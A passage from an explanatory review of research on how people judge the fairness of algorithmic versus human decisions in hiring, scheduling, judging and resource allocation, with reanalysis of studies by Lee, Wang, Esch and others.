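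On a scale from 1 to 7, staff rated the algorithm 3.35 for fairness and the team 3.52. They rated decisions based on quantitative factors 3.30 and decisions based on qualitative factors 3.58. The type of factor made a somewhat bigger difference than the decision-maker, but both differences were small. All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so on average staff did not consider any version particularly fair. Their commitment to the university was also slightly lower with the algorithm (3.63) than with the team (3.80).

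This experiment allows a rough check on the theory. If people rate algorithms lower only because they expect them to ignore qualities like leadership, the gap should close when an algorithm explicitly considers those qualities. The gap remained, and the effects of the decision-maker and the factors were additive, with no significant interaction. Newman and colleagues had anticipated this, suggesting that people may still think of an algorithm as reductionist whatever they read about it. They may be right, but part of the gap may also have nothing to do with accuracy. The gap was much smaller than in the first experiment (0.17 points against 0.71), as one would expect if stating the factors had removed most of it, but the two experiments also differed in participants and scenarios.

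Three more laboratory experiments, one using videos of participants' job interviews, supported the conclusion that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair because they seem to rest on less accurate information. The journal accepted the paper in March 2020, so the participants had probably never used a program that could discuss a cover letter with them. People who have may find it easier to believe that software can judge qualities like leadership. The researchers note that algorithms might be able to make such judgements, and that they were studying how people see algorithms.

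Accuracy may also depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee compared tasks that people think need data processing with tasks they think need human judgement. A layperson could reasonably trust an algorithm to schedule shifts but not to choose a manager.

### Correctability, representativeness and ethicality

Correctability means having opportunities to change or reverse wrong decisions. The plumber can imagine persuading a loan officer that the bank has confused her with a former tenant. She may find it harder to imagine persuading a program, or an employee who can see the program's answer but not the reason for it. But an algorithm has no pride to make it resist correction, and once somebody finds a fault in it, the bank can fix the fault for every customer at once. Still, most applicants want someone to reconsider their own case, and they are likely to look to a person for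 that.

Some of the evidence that people like correctable algorithms comes from the people who use them. Newman and colleagues describe experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which decision-makers were more comfortable relying on an algorithm when they could adjust its output by 2%, 5% or 10%. Applicants, however, don't control the adjustment. Newman and colleagues therefore predicted that letting a human only adjust an algorithm's decision would do little to make it seem fairer, since people would still see the decision as the algorithm's. On that view, human review would help only if the reviewer had real power over the result.

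Representativeness means that a procedure reflects the concerns of all the groups and individuals it affects. Voice is the most familiar way to provide it. An applicant can explain a two-year career gap in an interview, but an online form may have no box for it. Claudy and colleagues' participant who relied on charm also wanted to convey something a program would miss, though charm is more about influencing the decision-maker than being heard. An applicant from a group that employers have tended to overlook may doubt that either a manager or a program's designers had people like her in mind.

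A procedure meets the ethicality criterion if it is compatible with the moral and ethical values of the person judging it. An applicant may object on ethical grounds to any machine that makes decisions about people, however accurate it is. Claudy and colleagues attribute some of the general reluctance to rely on algorithms to the belief that machines lack a complete mind, and so cannot choose freely or reflect properly on the consequences of their actions. People who hold this belief may feel that nobody has taken responsibility for an algorithm's decision.

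Moral discomfort with algorithms is hard to tell apart from unfamiliarity with them. Newman and colleagues' first group of participants thought it much less typical for an algorithm than for managers to choose whom to lay off. The more typical a process seemed to them, the fairer they rated it (a correlation of 0.42). If people object partly because algorithms are new to this role, that part of the objection should fade as more employers use them, whereas a moral objection might not.

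Newman and colleagues recount that Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion, and could show that this was more efficient and equally accurate. The engineers rejected the idea even though accuracy was not in dispute, and the executive in charge concluded that Google "should let people make people decisions". Newman and colleagues suspect that the engineers wanted to keep control of decisions they made themselves. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how job applicants would react.

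### One hiring decision

In Claudy and colleagues' third experiment, participants imagined that they managed a shop and had applied for a post at a large department store. They could choose to be interviewed by the current manager or by an AI, and the interviewer would also make the hiring decision. The table shows how an applicant from a small, little-known shop might rate the two interviewers on each criterion, from 1 (fails the criterion) to 7 (fully meets it). The scores are invented.

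| Criterion | The manager | Score | The AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Asks each applicant different questions | 3 | Asks everyone the same questions | 6 |
| Bias suppression | May look down on small shops | 3 | Ignores a shop's reputation, unless its designers thought otherwise | 5 |
| Accuracy | Can tell how she would handle staff | 5 | Uses her sales and years of service but little else | 3 |
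| Correctability | Might reconsider if she points out a mistake | 5 | Gives a result that nobody at the store can change | 3 |
| Representativeness | Lets her explain why she stayed at a small shop | 5 | Has no question about it | 3 |
| Ethicality | Takes responsibility for the choice | 5 | Seems a cold way to decide about a career | 4 |

The AI scores higher on consistency and bias suppression, and the manager scores higher on the other four criteria. Leventhal used his weighted sum for deserved outcomes, but the same arithmetic works for procedures. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total for each interviewer. The next table shows these totals for three applicants who give identical scores but weight the criteria differently.

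| | Weighs all six equally | Fears prejudice | Has an unusual career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias suppression | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Correctability | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Representativeness | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ethicality | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Manager's total** | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| **AI's total** | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The applicant who fears prejudice rates the AI as fairer, and the other two rate the manager as fairer. The AI scores an average of 2.5 points higher on consistency and bias suppression, and the manager scores an average of 1.75 points higher on the other four criteria. If an applicant weights the criteria within each group equally, she will favour the AI when consistency and bias suppression together have more than 1.75 ÷ (1.75 + 2.5), or about 41%, of the total weight. If she weights all six criteria equally,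 those two have a third of the total. A researcher would therefore need to know her weights as well as the scores to predict which interviewer she would think fairer.

Claudy and colleagues' results suggest that the weights people give the criteria do change with their circumstances. Half of the 318 participants imagined that they worked at a prestigious store and that others in the industry respected them. The rest imagined that they worked at an insignificant store and that others looked down on them. In the respected group 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% in the other group. The second group also said that bias suppression had mattered more to their choice, rating it 4.14 on a five-point scale against 3.84 in the respected group. They gave more importance to impartiality as well, but the researchers found no difference on any other criterion they asked about. These results roughly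 fit Leventhal's remarks on self-interest.

The support is fairly weak, though. Participants seem to have rated the criteria after choosing an interviewer, so they may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons. The scenario also made the less respected group feel less qualified and less experienced than their competitors, which could have affected their choice as much as any fear of prejudice did. Even in this group, most people chose the manager.

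Scores will also vary between people. An applicant who likes the manager may rate the manager higher on every criterion. Claudy and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the fairness of the procedure itself. A fair procedure improved employees' attitudes and behaviour whether the decision-maker was a human, a robot or a computer system.

The weighted total predicts which procedure an applicant will think fairer, but not necessarily which she will prefer, because her chance of getting the job is not one of Leventhal's criteria. In Claudy and colleagues' first experiment, most participants chose the manager although they thought the AI more impartial, and they also thought the manager was more likely to hire them. Even if an applicant's total favours the AI, she may choose the manager because she expects to do better in an interview with a person.

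## What did Lee's 2018 experiment show?

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) reports an experiment Min Kyung Lee ran in September 2016. Her participants thought algorithms were much less fair than humans in "human" tasks, which people think need intuition or subjective judgement. Lee had predicted the opposite. Drawing partly on Leventhal, she argued that an algorithm follows the same procedure every time and has no emotions to sway it, so it should seem fairer in tasks that leave a human more room for bias. She expected little difference in "mechanical" tasks, which people think need data processing, because a human has little room for bias there. Her prediction is roughly what we would expect if people cared only about consistency and bias suppression.

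### Four workplaces

Lee recruited 321 people on Mechanical Turk and dropped those who failed attention checks, rushed through the survey or did not live in the United States, among others, which left 228. Each participant read one of eight versions of a workplace scenario, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decisions. Most versions had fewer than 30 participants.

In a factory, the decision-maker assigns Chris to check a machine component, using data on past breakdowns. In a coffee shop, it calls Riley in to work at a few hours' notice because customer numbers are rising. In a high-tech company, it reviews thousands of job applications, including Alex's, to choose people for final interviews. In a customer service centre, it evaluates Jayln's performance from the content and tone of recorded calls. Lee wrote about named characters rather than "you" because people are less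 likely to give socially desirable answers about somebody else.

Lee treated the factory and coffee shop decisions as mechanical tasks and the other two as human tasks, and checked this with a pilot survey of 21 people. They rated each task 1 if algorithms would do it better, 2 if both would do it equally well, and 3 if human managers would do it better. The averages were 1.4 for assigning work, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluation. So a "human task" in this experiment is one that people expect humans to do better, whether or not humans actually do.

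Participants in the algorithm versions also learned from a short definition that the algorithm decided without human intervention. Everyone then rated how fair the arrangement was for the worker, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Task | Manager | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment (mechanical) | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Scheduling (mechanical) | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Hiring (human) | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
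| Work evaluation (human) | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The gaps for hiring and evaluation are statistically significant, but those for work assignment and scheduling are not. Lee concluded that people see algorithms and managers as equally fair at mechanical tasks, but the samples are too small to support that. Based on her standard errors, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.3 points in the algorithm's favour to 0.9 in the manager's for work assignment, and from about 0.6 in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 in the manager's for scheduling. Both averages favour the manager, so it is quite possible that people see algorithms as modestly less fair at mechanical tasks.

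The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is much stronger. The average gap is 2.15 points for the human tasks and 0.33 for the mechanical ones. The difference between these gaps, 1.82 points, is the interaction between decision-maker and task type. It is about five times its standard error of about 0.36, large enough to detect even in a small experiment, where interactions are often missed.

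Ratings of trust followed the same pattern. Participants trusted a manager more than an algorithm to evaluate staff well (5.00 against 2.48), but trusted the two about equally to assign factory work (5.33 against 5.52). Participants also thought that Alex and Jayln would feel worse about an algorithm than about a manager. Lee had expected algorithms to provoke weaker emotions, since people don't think of them as having intentions.

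### The reasons people wrote

Lee asked participants to explain their ratings. In the factory scenario, they gave the manager and the algorithm similar scores, but for different reasons. Many thought it fair for a manager to assign the work because that is a manager's job, and one assumed that Chris's manager must be more qualified than Chris to hold the position. Those who read about the algorithm tended to write that it had no bias or would treat all employees the same.

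Authority is not one of Leventhal's six criteria, but participants relied on it in every task except scheduling. They seem to have inferred from a manager's position that the manager was competent. An algorithm holds no such position, so its score depended on what people believed about algorithms. Some participants said they did not completely trust the factory algorithm because it might have glitches or biased programming, but nobody mentioned that the manager might make a mistake.

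About half of those who read about the hiring algorithm thought it unfair. Most participants doubted that it could recognise a good candidate, because it would lack intuition, rely on keywords or ignore qualities that are hard to measure. "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases," one wrote of Alex. Others were more positive because they thought the algorithm would be efficient or would not be influenced by favouritism.

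These comments help explain why Lee's prediction failed. She was right that some people see algorithms as less biased. But most of the complaints were about accuracy, an objection Newman and colleagues also found later. For hiring and evaluation, these complaints seem to have outweighed the perceived reduction in bias. However, participants wrote their comments after choosing a rating, so some may have been justifying a dislike that had other causes.

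Some comments were about respect. One participant thought Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine", and another called automatic evaluation disrespectful. By contrast, two participants thought Chris might be proud that his manager had chosen him for the job. Both reactions fit Lind and Tyler's group value theory. Making the algorithm more accurate would not remove the complaint about disrespect.

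### A decision without a result

Lee did not vary the outcome. Alex's scenario ends with the review of applications and Jayln's ends with the evaluation, so participants never learned how the worker did. They may have imagined a result, and those who expected an algorithm to overlook good candidates may have imagined a worse one for Alex when an algorithm was choosing. If so, part of the 1.58-point gap is a reaction to an imagined rejection, but the experiment cannot show how much.

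Riley's shift is the only clearly unwelcome decision. Participants rated it low, more than two points below the factory assignment, whether an algorithm or a human made it. Most of their comments were about the short notice. The bad outcome may have mattered far more than who made the decision, but the coffee shop scenario differs from the factory one in other ways. It is also unclear whether participants were reacting to a shift Riley didn't want or one they thought he didn't deserve.

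Lee suggested that people might see an unwelcome hiring decision as fairer if a computer made it. She cited a 2012 study by Daniel Shank, in which people judged coercive behaviour to be more just when it came from computer agents than from humans. Her own experiment could not test this, because nobody in the hiring scenario is turned down.

The wording of the fairness question is also a problem. Participants rated, for example, how fair it was for Jayln "that the manager evaluates his performance". This is closer to asking who should evaluate employees than whether a particular evaluation was fair. Evaluating staff is an ordinary part of a manager's job, so the manager's score of 6.11 is not surprising. The 2.72-point gap could largely reflect the view that software should not evaluate staff at all, rather than a reaction to a particular decision.

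A single question also cannot separate procedural fairness from outcome fairness or respectful treatment. A participant who thought the algorithm was inaccurate and one who thought it was insulting would both have answered on the same scale. Because the question was about somebody else, it measured only an onlooker's judgement.

The tasks differ in more than the skills they need. The data are about machines and customers in the factory and the coffee shop, but about the worker in the other two workplaces. People may object to an algorithm judging a person even when they think the judgement needs no intuition, or they may be warier when a job or an appraisal is at stake. Lee based the scenarios on real workplaces, and acknowledges that this kept her from fully controlling how they differed. With only two scenarios of each kind, the experiment cannot show which difference produced the results.

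Participants were told that the algorithm acted without human intervention, which may also have lowered its scores, because Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that people thought an algorithm's allocation was fairer when they could adjust it. Lee herself worried that her definition might have made algorithms sound neutral, which would have raised their scores.

### What other comparisons found

A few years later, it was still unclear whether people generally think algorithms are less fair than humans. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies found by March 2021. Fourteen of them compared decisions by humans and algorithms, and their results conflicted.

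Some studies support Lee's distinction. In a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, people thought algorithms were fairer for simple decisions but humans were fairer for complex ones, because they believed algorithms would not consider particular circumstances. Several studies of hiring and criminal justice also found that people preferred human decisions.

Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Choosing university students seems to need at least as much subjective judgement as choosing job applicants, yet Marcinkowski and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated algorithmic admissions higher than human ones on both procedural and outcome fairness. In the same year, Araujo and colleagues found no overall difference in how people rated algorithms and humans in the media, health and justice, but people saw algorithms as fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice. If wariness about high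 stakes explained Lee's results, people should have rated the algorithms as less fair in those cases.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ask the question. When Helberger and colleagues asked whether a human or a computer would make a fairer decision, 54% chose the computer and 33% chose the human. A general question like this may make people think of a computer's impartiality, while a story about Alex, who has a good résumé but the wrong keywords, encourages them to think about exceptions.

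The researchers also measured different things. Starke and colleagues report that seven of the 39 studies used a single fairness question, as Lee did, while 16 adapted longer questionnaires written for human decisions, and that nobody had validated a questionnaire for algorithmic ones. In one experiment in Germany and the United States, participants rated algorithms higher on consistency and humans higher on personableness, so a study that measured only one of these qualities could have found either algorithms or humans ahead, depending on which it measured.

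Reactions also depend on what people think of the particular human making the decision. In a study of automated policing in the United States, Black respondents rated automated decisions fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that the human decision-makers did not represent their group. Lee told participants nothing about the managers in her experiment, which probably left them free to imagine a reasonably competent and impartial one.

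Later researchers agree that the type of decision matters, but not always on how. In *Humans versus machines*, an experiment on attitudes to automated decisions, respondents rated computer-supported decisions about jobs and prison as less fair than those in other contexts. Job and prison decisions both involve judging a person, as Lee's human tasks do. But *Rejected by an AI?* describes the findings on the process fairness of AI hiring as mixed, with some studies finding no difference from humans. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) still relies on Lee's experiment to support the claim that the type of decision matters. Some tasks also don't clearly fit either of Lee's categories. For example, participants in a 2025 resource allocation experiment rated its tasks near the middle of the scale.

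### Algorithmic judges

Changing the details of one kind of decision is a cleaner test than comparing a factory with a call centre. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system that applied the law and earlier rulings would decide the case. Some participants read about a simple case. Others read a version with technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, or emotional ones, such as a partner's mental health problems. Participants rated the technical and emotional versions as equally complicated.

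The researchers measured trust by averaging ratings, from 1 to 9, of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed. In the first experiment, with 608 participants, the human judge scored 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71. In the second, with 1,214, the scores were 6.58 and 5.65. The gap in willingness to take the case to court was larger, at 8.39 for the human judge and 5.61 for the algorithm on an 11-point scale in the first experiment, although participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

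Emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm in both experiments but technical ones did not, roughly as Lee's distinction would suggest. In the second experiment, both kinds lowered trust in the human judge, so the judge's advantage over the algorithm was smallest in technically complicated cases.

But this effect was small. When Yalcin and colleagues pooled 3,039 participants from all their studies, the interaction between the judge and the type of case explained about 0.3% of the variance in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Whether the judge was a human or an algorithm explained about 7%. In Lee's experiment, the gap between human and algorithm ranged from small to very large, depending on the type of task. Perhaps people think even a simple divorce needs a human. Much of Lee's effect may also have come from other differences between her workplaces, which the divorce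 experiments held constant.

Participants in these experiments imagined their own case, which fixes one weakness of Lee's, but they still had no outcome to react to. The couple had already agreed, the added complications did not change the result, and participants rated the judge before any ruling. The trust score also combines fairness with predictability, and people may well expect a computer to be predictable, so the score could understate how unfair they thought the algorithm was.

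### Have views of human tasks changed?

Lee expected views of human tasks to change. She pointed out that people once thought only humans could recognise speech, and that algorithms might soon evaluate job applications as well as people do or better. If so, she thought, people might no longer care whether an algorithm or a human made these decisions. She also raised the possibility that people would come to see evaluating others as mechanical work and respect it less.

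The closest recent study to a replication is Pomrehn and Wehner's *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* (2025). They adapted Lee's scenarios on assigning work and evaluating performance, added one on choosing who gets training, and showed them to 354 employees in Germany. They do not say when they collected their data. They measured privacy concerns, how creepy the situation felt, and whether employees would have an opportunity to show what they could do, but not fairness. Earlier research had found that ratings of this opportunity to perform consistently predict perceived fairness.

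They could not replicate Lee's pattern. Replacing a manager with an algorithm lowered ratings of the opportunity to perform in all three contexts, but the largest drop was in work assignment, the supposedly mechanical one. For scenarios that gave little detail about how the decision was made, their regression implies a fall of 1.24 points on a five-point scale for work assignment, 0.79 for performance evaluation and 0.30 for training.

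Employees thought an algorithm gave them about as little opportunity in work assignment as in performance evaluation. The drop from manager to algorithm was larger in work assignment because employees rated human managers higher there. As in the ratings of Riley's shift, the task affected creepiness more than the decision-maker did. Creepiness was 1.43 points higher when a manager evaluated performance than when a manager assigned work, and 0.45 points higher when an algorithm assigned work than when a manager did.

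Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that German employees may associate work assignment with a good relationship with their supervisor, and so see it as more of a human task than Americans do. They also suggest that people may have become more familiar with AI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Both explanations are guesses, since the study has no American group or earlier wave for comparison. The study doesn't directly contradict Lee, because an employee could feel unable to show her skills to an algorithm and still think it fair for the algorithm to assign routine work. But it does give a reason to doubt that Lee's classification holds everywhere, since she derived it from 21 people in 2016.

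*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys of Swiss adults that used the same questions, one before ChatGPT came out and one after. The first covered about 1,500 people in January and February 2022, and the second covered a similar number of different people in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of the seven decision-making scenarios. The share of respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

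If better technology quickly made people comfortable with it, one would expect the opposite. But the surveys cannot isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because much else changed in those 17 months, including the amount of news coverage of AI. They also measured acceptance rather than perceived fairness. Someone may think an algorithm would decide fairly but still object to using it, perhaps because of the jobs it would replace.

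The fall in acceptance also came early. In the summer of 2023 most people had known about conversational AI for less than a year, and the systems have improved a great deal since then. Many objections Lee's participants raised in 2016, such as that software only matches keywords and cannot judge tone of voice, describe the programs of that time better than those of 2026. If accuracy was the main concern, these objections should weaken as people notice the improvement, but an objection to being judged by a machine at all might not.

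## When an algorithm decides, how much does the outcome outweigh the process?

Lee's participants never learned whether Alex got an interview, so her results can't show whether a rejection would have mattered more or less than how the algorithm worked. In two later experiments better suited to this question, an algorithm made every decision and the researchers randomly assigned good and bad results. On average, the result affected fairness ratings much more than anything else they varied. The difference is hard to express as a single number, though, because they varied the result far more strongly than the process.

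### Passing or failing a qualification

Wang and colleagues ran their experiment in January and February 2019 with 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Master qualification, which gives access to tasks that usually pay more. Each worker read how the organisation had built the algorithm, saw a table of its error rates for different genders, ages and races, and had to answer quiz questions before continuing. Workers then predicted whether the algorithm would pass them and entered their worker ID so that it could supposedly check their record. The researchers then told each worker that they had passed or failed, and revealed only at the end that the result was random and the description invented.

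Some workers saw nearly equal error rates, such as 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. Others saw unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. After learning their result, workers said how far they agreed with six statements about the process, which the researchers averaged into a fairness score from 1 to 7. Their regression gives:

score = 4.28 − 1.03 × failed − 0.40 × unequal error rates + 0.66 × expected to pass

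A worker who expected to pass, did pass and saw equal error rates would therefore give a rating of about 4.9. Failing lowers this to 3.9, while unequal error rates lower it only to 4.5. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of failing as twice that of group bias, but it is 2.6 times as large.

The researchers also compare how much variance each factor explains. A regression with the worker's outcome has an adjusted R-squared (variance explained, with a small penalty for each extra variable) of 0.161, and one with the error rates has 0.055. Both regressions also include whether workers expected to pass, so neither figure measures one factor alone. Outcomes and error tables were assigned at random, so the three variables should be nearly unrelated and their shares of the variance should roughly add up. Without the penalty, outcome and expectation together explain 16.4% of the variance, error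 rates and expectation 5.9%, and all three 18.2%. Expectation alone therefore explains about 16.4 + 5.9 − 18.2 = 4.1%, which leaves about 12.3% for the outcome and 1.8% for the error rates.

By this measure the outcome matters nearly seven times as much as group bias. This is consistent with the ratio of 2.6, because variance explained grows with the square of an effect, and 2.6 squared is about 6.8. Variance explained also depends on how many people fail. Wang and colleagues failed about half the workers, the proportion that makes the outcome's share largest. If they had failed one in ten, the same one-point effect would have explained only about 5% of the variance.

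### Who built the algorithm

The researchers varied four features of how the organisation developed and used the algorithm. The organisation published many details or none. Its own computer scientists built the algorithm, either alone or with other staff, or an outside company built it. The algorithm used machine learning or rules written by experts. It either made the decision alone or passed its result to staff, who considered each case. None of these features had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variance.

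That figure is misleadingly small, because two of the features changed how workers reacted to unequal error rates. The table gives the estimated effect of unequal error rates on the fairness score, calculated by adding up the coefficients in the study's regression with interactions and assuming that equal numbers of workers saw each version.

| What workers read about the algorithm | Effect of unequal error rates |
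|---|---|
| An outside company built it | −1.05 |
| The organisation's computer scientists built it | −0.08 |
| Computer scientists and other staff built it | +0.02 |
| The organisation publishes nothing about it | −0.13 |
| The organisation publishes many details | −0.62 |

Unequal error rates lowered scores as much as failing did when an outside company had built the algorithm, but hardly at all when the organisation had built it. The in-house versions scored 0.3 to 0.4 points below the outsourced one when error rates were equal, and 0.6 to 0.7 points above it when they were unequal. These differences largely cancel out in an average, so workers may care who built the algorithm even if the average effect is negligible.

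Wang and colleagues suggest that workers may trust an in-house team to have had a good reason for unequal error rates, such as higher overall accuracy, but doubt that an outside company has their interests in mind. They also suggest that publishing details leads people to expect a fairer process, so evidence of bias disappoints them more. Both explanations are post hoc. The outsourcing result is statistically strong, but the transparency result is barely significant and was one of ten interactions in the regression.

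Both of these interactions involve bias against groups, and neither involves the worker's own result. Going by Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, the process should matter more to workers who failed, but none of the development features had a significantly different effect on them. This is weak evidence against the older theory. The estimated interaction between transparency and failing was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so a moderate interaction in either direction remains possible.

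Women reacted more strongly to failing than men did, and people without a bachelor's degree reacted more strongly than those with a postgraduate one. Wang and colleagues conclude that education can help people think beyond their own interests. But only 70 workers had more than a bachelor's degree, and the researchers tested 22 interactions with personal characteristics. Three were significant, when about one would be expected to be by chance.

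### Three levels of explanation

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested the interaction between outcome and process more directly, with 929 German adults. Each participant imagined four situations in which an AI system shared out tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots or kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same. They got the option they wanted in two situations and something else in the other two.

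The researchers also assigned each participant to one of three levels of transparency. With low transparency, participants saw an empty screen before the result. With balanced transparency, they read a short list of the factors the AI had weighed. With high transparency, they saw a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of the group's preferences. The researchers expected the balanced version to work best, especially after a bad outcome. Participants also rated each task on a slider from entirely human to entirely mechanical.

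The table gives the Bayes factors for each effect, where values near 0 are evidence against it.

| Rating | Outcome | Transparency | Task type | Outcome × transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 2.9 × 10¹⁵³ | about 0 | 2,426 | about 0 |
| Outcome fairness | infinite | about 0 | 127 | 0.003 |
| Trust | 3.7 × 10¹⁵⁵ | about 0 | 1,315 | about 0 |
| Acceptance | 7.6 × 10¹⁵⁹ | 0.003 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 0.013 |
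| Intention to use | 5.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | 0.001 | 2,063 | 0.001 |

The infinite value presumably means that the number was too large for the software to store. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, and here the evidence for a task-type effect is overwhelming although the effect is small. Getting the preferred option raised outcome fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale and procedural fairness by 0.83. Rating a task as more mechanical by one standard deviation, or nearly 30 points on the 100-point slider, went with increases of only 0.11 and 0.09.

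The rise in procedural fairness ratings is the more surprising of the two outcome effects, because the procedure was the same for winners and losers. Some of the rise may reflect reasonable answers to the questions. Colquitt's procedural scale, which the researchers used in German, includes a question about whether people had influence over the outcome. Someone who asked for a garden plot and got it can sensibly answer yes.

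The near-zero values for transparency depend partly on the statistical settings. The researchers kept the defaults of their software, brms, which allow for regression coefficients of any size and so favour "no effect". Even so, a rough calculation suggests that any effect of transparency on average ratings is likely to be small. With about 310 people at each level, and assuming that people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 0.06, so the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 points.

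The Bayes factors for interactions with task type are harder to trust. For outcome fairness, the researchers report a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹ for an interaction between outcome and task type, but factors of only 2,856 for the effect of task type after bad outcomes and 11 after good ones. Both effects run in the same direction, so the interaction, which is the difference between them, is smaller than the larger effect and should normally be harder to detect.

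### Does this refute the older theory?

The evidence against an interaction between outcome and transparency conflicts with what Esch and colleagues inferred from Brockner and Wiesenfeld, that explanations should matter more to people who lose. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld's interaction is between the outcome and how fair people think the process is. In this experiment, the level of transparency did not change how fair participants thought the procedure was, so varying transparency could not test whether procedural fairness softens a bad outcome.

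All the participants also had the same amount of voice, since the AI asked for their preferences before deciding. Nobody faced an AI that ignored their answers or confused them with someone else. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations covered how the AI decided but not why a particular person got their result, and that voice, accuracy and correctability may matter too. Their experiment is good evidence that these explanations didn't help, but much weaker evidence about fair and unfair processes in general.

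Wang and colleagues have similar doubts about their own descriptions. Workers may not have believed them, or may not have understood why it matters who builds an algorithm. Workers also disagreed about what would be fairer. One wanted "some human oversight", while another thought the process somewhat fair because it excluded human error. If a feature raises some people's ratings and lowers others', the average can stay the same even though the feature matters to nearly everyone.

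### A verdict against a table

In both experiments, the outcome had a larger effect than the process, but this comparison depends on how strongly each was varied. Workers who failed got the worst result available, while the error table showed women a rate of 10.7% instead of 6.3%, which is far from the worst imaginable. If the effect grew in proportion to the gap between men and women, which nobody has tested, the gap would have needed to be about 21 percentage points, rather than the 8 that workers saw, to have as large an effect as failing.

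The timing also favoured the outcome. Workers saw the error table early on, then took a quiz, made a prediction and entered their ID. They learned their result immediately before rating fairness. Unlike the group-level table, the result was also about them personally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have forgotten details by the time they rated fairness, and that different error rates might have changed the ranking.

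It also isn't obvious that the error table should count as an outcome. Wang and colleagues treat it as an outcome for groups, but to an individual worker, a table showing that an algorithm makes more mistakes about women is information about how well the procedure works, so it bears on Leventhal's criteria of accuracy and bias suppression. If the table counts as part of the process, the process had a clear effect in this experiment, and for outsourced algorithms it mattered about as much as the outcome.

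The outcome still matters. Esaiasson and colleagues found a similar imbalance towards outcomes with human authorities in Sweden, in research that compared very different ways of deciding. Esch and colleagues later studied real university topic allocations and found that favourability shaped students' perceptions, while the decision-maker label did not. However, the two algorithm experiments cannot support a general ratio, such as "outcomes count 2.6 times as much as process".

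### Bias or reasonable inference?

Researchers often call the effect of a favourable outcome a bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey explain that using the outcome to judge a decision is a bias only if the person judging already has all the relevant information. People usually don't know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad.

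They created that situation by giving 20 students medical cases with the risks stated. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the ratings by 0.70 on average. The preregistered replication *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), with 692 participants, also found an outcome effect. People therefore give outcomes more weight than the evidence warrants, at least as onlookers.

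Wang and colleagues' workers were in a different position. A worker knew her own record but not how the algorithm assessed it. Suppose she is 90% sure that she deserves to pass, and thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be a good one that is wrong 5% of the time or a poor one that is wrong 30% of the time. The chance of failing is then:

- with the good algorithm: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14
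- with the poor algorithm: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34

If she fails, the probability that the algorithm is poor rises from 50% to 0.34 ÷ (0.14 + 0.34), or 71%. If she passes, it falls to 43%. She could therefore rate the algorithm lower after failing without any self-serving motive. Likewise, when the plumber with spotless accounts is refused a loan by her bank, a mix-up of files becomes a more plausible explanation.

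Most of the workers could have reasoned like this, because 426 of the 579 expected to pass. According to *Attributing the causes of group performance*, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued similarly in 1972 that someone who expects to succeed will naturally blame a failure on outside causes, whether or not it protects their pride. The fairness score also invites such reasoning, because one of its six statements was that the process "will make mistakes". A worker with good grounds to think the algorithm made a mistake about her should agree with that statement.

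This may not explain everything, for two reasons. First, the workers had just seen error rates, mostly around 6% in the equal version, and anyone who believed them had less reason to revise their view of the algorithm after one result. Second, workers who expected to fail still rated the process lower when they failed (p = 0.02). If they thought they deserved to fail, failing should have made the algorithm look more accurate.

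But the researchers had asked workers what they expected the algorithm to decide, not what they thought they deserved. One woman over 54 expected to fail because she thought the system put her at two disadvantages, so to her, failing would confirm that the algorithm was biased. The lowest ratings came from workers who expected to fail and did. The experiment can't distinguish those who had a low opinion of their own work from those who had a low opinion of the algorithm.

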